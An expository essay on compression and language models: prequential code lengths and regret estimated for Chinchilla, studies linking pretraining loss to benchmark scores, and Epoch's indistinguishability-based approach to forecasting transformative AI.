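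The condition requires the trained model to give its training labels at least as high a probability as anyone could who knew only the inputs, the final parameters and how the algorithm behaves. A model that fits its training data almost perfectly can satisfy this, but ordinary language-model pretraining does not. Averaged over possible datasets, the condition requires the final model to encode its training text in no more bits than the text's entropy. After a single pass, a model's loss on its training text is about the same as on new text, where the average loss of any model is at least the entropy. The regret may still exceed the description length in pretraining, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

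Yang and colleagues also measured the regret of 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training loss, higher than that of any rival measure they compared. Some of that correlation arises because both quantities are calculated by subtracting the final training loss, so more memorisation raises both. On CIFAR-100, three networks that had barely learned their training data had negative regret, so their regret can't be a description length.

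Another approach is to construct a real code for a model and compare code lengths. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) does this with two networks, a teacher that trains on real text and a student that the receiver will rebuild. The student generates numbered candidate texts using randomness shared with the receiver. The sender selects one candidate, in such a way that the selected texts follow the teacher's distribution, and transmits its number. The student trains on that text, and the receiver regenerates it from the number and repeats the update. Each step takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, so the code length depends on how much the two disagree and not on the entropy of the text.

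For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, this code takes about one bit per parameter. Finzi and colleagues found that the regret is typically several times longer than the requential code, so it overstated the size of the model in these comparisons, though the two correlate well across datasets. The comparison isn't exact, because the code describes the student, which only approximates the network that trained on real text. Qiu and colleagues calculated the lengths without sending any messages, because the time to encode a step grows exponentially with the divergence.

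### An estimate for Chinchilla

A scaling law gives a loss for every amount of training text, so it can also give an estimate of the area. Take Hoffmann's law and hold the number of parameters N fixed. After u tokens the loss is E + A/N^α + B/u^β, and after all D tokens it is E + A/N^α + B/D^β. The first two terms cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

R = ∫₀ᴰ (B·u^−β − B·D^−β) du = B·D^(1−β)/(1−β) − B·D^(1−β) = β/(1−β) · B · D^(1−β)

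Finzi and colleagues derive the same expression. With the original constants and Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, B/D^β is 0.1423 nats and β/(1−β) is 0.398. The regret is therefore 0.0567 nats per token, or 7.9 × 10¹⁰ nats in all, which is about 14 GB. The replication by Besiroglu and colleagues supplies a second set of constants:

| | Original constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, encoded with the final model | 485 GB | 498 GB |
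| Prequential regret | 14 GB | 11 GB |
| Regret per parameter | 1.6 bits | 1.25 bits |
| Whole prequential code | 499 GB | 509 GB |
| Two-part code with 16-bit weights | 625 GB | 638 GB |

On either fit, the regret is about a tenth or less of the 140 GB that the weights occupy. The regret does not depend on the uncertain floor E, so the two estimates differ only because the fits predict different declines in loss with more data.

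At four to five bytes per token, the raw training text would take 5.6 to 7 terabytes. The prequential code is 7% to 9% of that size, including the bits needed to learn the model. The objection about huge models therefore fails for Chinchilla's training text, but it still holds for a single gigabyte of Wikipedia. A receiver who wanted only that gigabyte would first need either the whole 500 GB training message or the weights, which would take almost 9 GB even at one bit per parameter.

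The formula also implies that larger models store less information per parameter when data grows in proportion to model size. With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the original constants give a regret of about 74 GB, or 0.85 bits per parameter. Qiu and colleagues measured a similar decline with their own coding method. Excluding the smallest models, their code length per parameter falls as a power law in model size.

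### What the estimate leaves out

Hoffmann's law describes the final losses of separate training runs, while the prequential code needs the losses along one run. The two differ because developers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of each update, towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. Partway through a long run the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than that of a shorter run that ended at the same number of tokens. Chinchilla's real area was therefore probably larger than 14 GB. Retraining a fresh network at intervals, as Blier and Ollivier did, would match the law better but use more compute.

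The integral also starts at zero tokens, where the formula gives an infinite loss. The runs used to fit the law had at least 5 billion tokens, but the range below that contributes only about 5% of the integral with the original constants.

When training repeats data, only the losses from the first pass count towards L_preq. The receiver has the text after that pass, so the sender transmits nothing more. Repetition may also lead the final model to memorise the text, which lowers L_final and raises the regret. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on 100 million tokens, the length of its code grew faster than its training loss fell. Their upper bound on its loss on new text, which depends on both, was lowest after about one pass.

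Saving these bits takes more computation. A receiver who has the weights needs about 2 × N × D operations to decode the training text, or 2 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. A prequential receiver has to repeat the whole training run, which takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, to save about 126 GB. Rounding differences between machines are a risk during training too, since a single one could leave the sender and receiver with different networks.

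## Does falling loss bring more general capabilities?

Developers don't train language models to save disk space. They lower the loss because they expect models with a lower loss to be better at other tasks, such as answering exam questions and writing software. The argument for this expectation has four premises:

1. More parameters, data and compute lower the loss predictably.
2. A model with a lower loss on broad text has captured more of the regularities in that text.
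3. Once a model has captured the easy regularities, such as spelling and grammar, the remaining ones require knowledge and reasoning.
4. What a model learns in order to predict text also helps it with other tasks.

Scaling laws support the claim that loss falls predictably, at least within the range researchers have tested. The claim that a model with lower loss has captured more regularities in text is nearly true by definition, because a model can only shorten the code for new text by predicting it better. Most of the disagreement is about whether the remaining regularities require reasoning, and whether what a model learns transfers to other tasks.

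### The last bits

The writer Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), published soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, makes the best-known case that falling loss brings more general capabilities. It follows a model's loss through training, measured in bits per character. The loss is 8 bits when the model guesses at random. It falls to about 5 as the model learns how often each letter occurs, to 3 or 4 as it learns words and punctuation, and to just under 3 as it learns which words occur together. At about 2 bits the model's sentences start to make sense, and further progress is slow.

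Branwen's example of something a model learns late is the pronoun in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that picks "he" or "she" at random has a loss of one bit on the pronoun, while a model that uses the name to predict it has a loss near zero. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is 0.014 bits per character. Rarer mistakes, such as calling a character alive and then dead ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character on average. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. He argues that "the last bits are deepest" because the gap between models and people contains the hard material, including causal reasoning and other people's intentions.

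Branwen had doubts about the argument himself. Logical reasoning might leave such a faint trace in text that a model would need more text than exists to learn it, or a model might use all its capacity on surface facts. GPT-3 persuaded him because it could do things that GPT-2 could not. He writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits per token and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the reduction was about 25%. GPT-3's new abilities therefore came with a smaller drop in loss than he reported. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted when these abilities would appear.

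In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous writer nost (2021) accepted that loss would keep falling and that perfect prediction would require most human abilities, but objected that progress might come too slowly. The abilities that matter might all lie in the last small fraction of loss above the entropy, too small to measure and impractical to reach. As evidence, nost noted that GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been trained further on each task. nost published the essay as an unfinished draft and no longer endorsed all of it. Its prediction that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not has failed. But later models also had other kinds of training, so their success doesn't show that lower loss was responsible.

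OpenAI researchers defended the argument in April 2025, in a recorded discussion of how they had trained GPT-4.5, then the company's largest model. One of them described Solomonoff induction as the ideal form of intelligence. Solomonoff induction predicts the next piece of data by averaging the predictions of every program that could have produced the data so far, with more weight on shorter programs. No computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce an answer. The researcher suggested that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, approximates this ideal by looking for a short program that explains everything people have written. The analogy is loose because pretraining adjusts the weights of one fixed network, so theorems about a search over all programs do not apply to it.

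According to the discussion, the team preferred to judge its models by their loss on text they could not have seen, because a model trained on the whole internet may have seen the answers to public tests. Its favourite such text was OpenAI's own unpublished code. One participant reported from experience that lower loss means "greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways", but this gives no way to predict which abilities will improve.

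### Loss and test scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested the link between compression and capability in 31 base models from many developers. Base models have been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions. The team measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, using recent text to reduce the chance that a model had trained on it. They then compared these measurements with the models' scores on 12 tests. Every model used the same context length of 1,900 tokens.

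Averaged over all tests and texts, the correlation between score and code length was −0.93, where −1 would put every model on a straight falling line. The link was also strong for individual tests:

| Test | Task | Text compressed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | Web pages | −0.951 |
| DS-1000 | Write data-science code | Python code | −0.946 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions | Web pages | −0.890 |
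| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest ending to a passage | Web pages | −0.881 |

The link was weaker for HellaSwag partly because most models already scored above 80%, which left little room for scores to differ. For MMLU, the correlation strengthened to −0.930 when the team compressed textbooks instead of web pages. Correlations were much weaker when the text did not suit the task, such as when the team compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages.

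The three correlations for web pages rest on only 19 general-purpose models, several from the same families. For the mathematics tests, Huang and colleagues left out three Qwen models that had probably trained on test questions. They had independent evidence of this training, but the omission also strengthens the correlation. More fundamentally, a developer with more compute and better data tends to produce a model better at both compression and tests, so the correlation would be high even if the bits a model saved had little to do with the questions it answered.

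Across the 80 models in Uncheatable Eval, Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.884 between compression of technical text and MMLU accuracy, and −0.871 for all their text types together. After they removed the general trend across models, models that compressed scientific papers unusually well for their level usually did the same for code (correlation 0.838), but compression of code and compression of news were almost uncorrelated (−0.015). Scale therefore seems to improve prediction of every kind of text, while a developer's choice of data seems to add strengths only within related kinds.

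The relationship may also not be linear. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested code models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about programs in several languages. Base models often lose marks because their answers have the wrong format, so the team first briefly trained each model on about 5,000 correctly formatted examples. The logarithm of the score then fell linearly as bits per character rose, with a typical error of 0.057. A straight line fitted to the scores themselves had a typical error of 0.115, but the two errors are on different scales, so the comparison is only approximate.

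If the logarithmic fit is right, equal savings in bits multiply the score by the same factor, so later savings add more points than earlier ones. One would expect this from Branwen's argument, although the pattern has to end before scores reach 100%.

None of these studies shows when an ability first appears. Huang and colleagues used only well-trained models, because weak ones score close to chance and their results are mostly noise. A smooth loss curve does not rule out sudden gains in individual skills. If a thousand skills each appear abruptly at a different scale, and each saves a tiny number of bits, the average loss falls smoothly while the score on any one skill jumps.

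### What an average can hide

Loss is an average over all tokens, and only a few of them may depend on reasoning. Suppose ten tokens in a text of 10,000 state the result of a reasoning step. Model A gives each of the ten a probability of 1/2, and Model B gives each a probability of 1/1,024. Encoding these ten tokens takes 10 bits with Model A and 100 with Model B. If Model B saves 0.009 bits on each of the other tokens, perhaps by guessing punctuation better, the two models have almost the same loss, but Model A gets about half of the reasoning steps right and Model B gets almost none.

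This trade-off disappears as the loss approaches the entropy, because a KL divergence of zero means that the model's probabilities match the source's everywhere, including on those few tokens. At practical scales, however, a low overall divergence guarantees very little about them. If they make up one-thousandth of a text, their average divergence can be up to a thousand times the overall figure. Hoffmann's original constants give Chinchilla a divergence of 0.228 nats per token, which allows an average of 228 nats on those rare tokens. To guarantee an average of at most 1 nat on them, the overall divergence would have to fall to 0.001 nats, which by the same formula would take more than 10¹⁵ times Chinchilla's compute.

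The better reply is that, in practice, models trained in similar ways on similar data tend to improve at many things together, which is why the correlations are high. Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by measuring loss only on the answers, or on text that resembles the task, as Huang and colleagues did with textbooks.

### When a higher loss transfers better

Finzi and colleagues object for a different reason, that loss measures the randomness left over after training and not the structure a model has learned. They call this learnable structure epiplexity and define it as the information in whichever model gives the shortest total description of the data within a fixed compute budget.

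To test the idea, Finzi and colleagues trained models on a large collection of chess games, with either the moves or the final board position written first. A model can work out the final position from the moves with simple rules, but working out the moves from the final position is much harder, just as factoring a number is harder than multiplying its prime factors. The board-first order gave a higher loss and, by the team's estimate, a higher epiplexity.

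The team then trained both models further on two new tasks. The models did equally well on chess puzzles, where they had to find the best move. The model with the harder training order was significantly more accurate at judging how far ahead one player was in a given position, probably because it had to build a better representation of the board to infer the missing moves.

The experiment refutes the rule that the model with the lower training loss transfers better. It is weaker evidence against the scaling argument, which compares losses on the same text in the same order. The two chess models were trained on different prediction problems, so their losses differ partly because one problem is harder than the other. The tie on puzzles is also consistent with Finzi and colleagues' own warning that a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a particular task.

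Their distinction between learnable structure and unpredictable detail helps explain why lowering loss matters more on some kinds of data than on others. In a set of small images, more than 99% of the information was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. Of the three datasets they compared, web text had the most learnable structure, followed by chess. This fits the observation that pretraining on text transfers more widely than pretraining on images.

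### Abilities outside the pretraining loss

Much of what current models can do comes from training after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts, such as code that passes its tests, more likely. This process does not reward the model for predicting ordinary text. Huang and colleagues excluded models with later training because such models are no longer general-purpose compressors, and Tan and colleagues note that compression rates do not capture the ability to follow instructions. A developer can therefore make a model much more capable without lowering its loss on ordinary text.

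OpenAI was both scaling up pretraining and developing reasoning models when it released GPT-4.5. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI took pretraining further with this model and meant it to be more general-purpose than its reasoning models, which focused on science and mathematics. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) credits the extra pretraining with making the model better at recognising patterns and drawing connections "without reasoning".

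Still, pretraining loss affects how well reinforcement learning can work, because a model must sometimes succeed before reinforcement learning can reward it. A solution's code length determines how often the model generates it. If the model needs 40 bits to encode a solution, it will generate that solution about once in a trillion attempts. If further pretraining cuts the code to 10 bits, the solution appears about once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to find it and make it common.

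Extra information in the prompt can also improve results without changing the loss. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the output that the prompt resolves. If the output has 10 bits of entropy and the prompt determines 8 of them, the ceiling is 0.8. Scale can't raise this ceiling, but adding retrieved documents or a calculator's result to the prompt can, because they supply some of the missing bits.

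Work can still be good when the ceiling is low. For example, a request for a poem leaves most of the words undetermined, but many different poems would satisfy it. Majumdar's measure counts this freedom as a shortfall unless the task is defined so that all acceptable outputs are treated as equivalent.

### Epoch's direct approach

If loss tracks ability, a scaling law might predict when models will match people. An early attempt, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, fitted test accuracy against loss and used Kaplan's laws to estimate the loss of larger models. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of the research group Epoch proposed a method that needs no tests. They asked how much text a judge must read to tell a model from a person.

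The calculation starts with an ideal judge who knows the true probabilities P and the model's probabilities Q. The judge begins with even odds and multiplies them by P/Q after each token. When the text is human, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by the KL divergence per token, which gives

tokens needed ≈ ln(odds required) / D(P‖Q)

For odds of 100:1, the numerator is 4.6 nats. Hoffmann's original constants supply the divergence, as the part of the loss above the fitted floor:

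| | Divergence, nats per token | Tokens needed | Tokens needed if the floor is 0.05 nats higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.228 | 20 | 26 |
| Ten times the parameters and tokens | 0.113 | 41 | 73 |

Halving the divergence doubles the length of text over which the model can pass as human. The last column uses the same losses but a different floor, and the choice of floor matters more as the model improves.

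Epoch's staff guessed that a person would need about 53 times as much text as the ideal judge, with a wide range around that figure. They used the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, as a guide to how long a model must stay convincing before it could transform the economy. At odds of 100:1, these figures imply that the divergence would have to fall to about 0.044 nats per token. An error of 0.05 nats in the floor is larger than that, so the answer depends on a part of the curve far beyond the models used to fit it.

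The method also assumes that a model is as competent as an expert if nobody can tell its work from the expert's. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, gives the example of a software project that could equally have come from an expert programmer or an AI. Passing such a test would be sufficient evidence of skill, but a model could be skilled without passing it. A Go program, for example, can play brilliantly and still be easy to tell from a person. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound on the compute required.

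The upper bound does not cover the case where the judge reads the model's text instead of a person's. The evidence per token is then the divergence in the other direction, D(Q‖P). The loss does not measure this divergence, which can be much larger if the model sometimes writes things that no person would.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) combined the method with trends in investment, hardware and algorithms to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The median date was 2036 in an early version. After Epoch revised its inputs, the median was 2029, with a 57% chance of arrival by 2030. Epoch presented the forecast as an illustration of what the trends implied, not as its overall view.

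Recent forecasts rely on different evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) bases its forecast mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one lab. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Epoch's model treated better algorithms as extra compute, at a rate based on progress in computer vision. That adjustment covers methods that reach a given loss with less compute, but not methods such as reinforcement learning that raise ability without lowering the pretraining loss.
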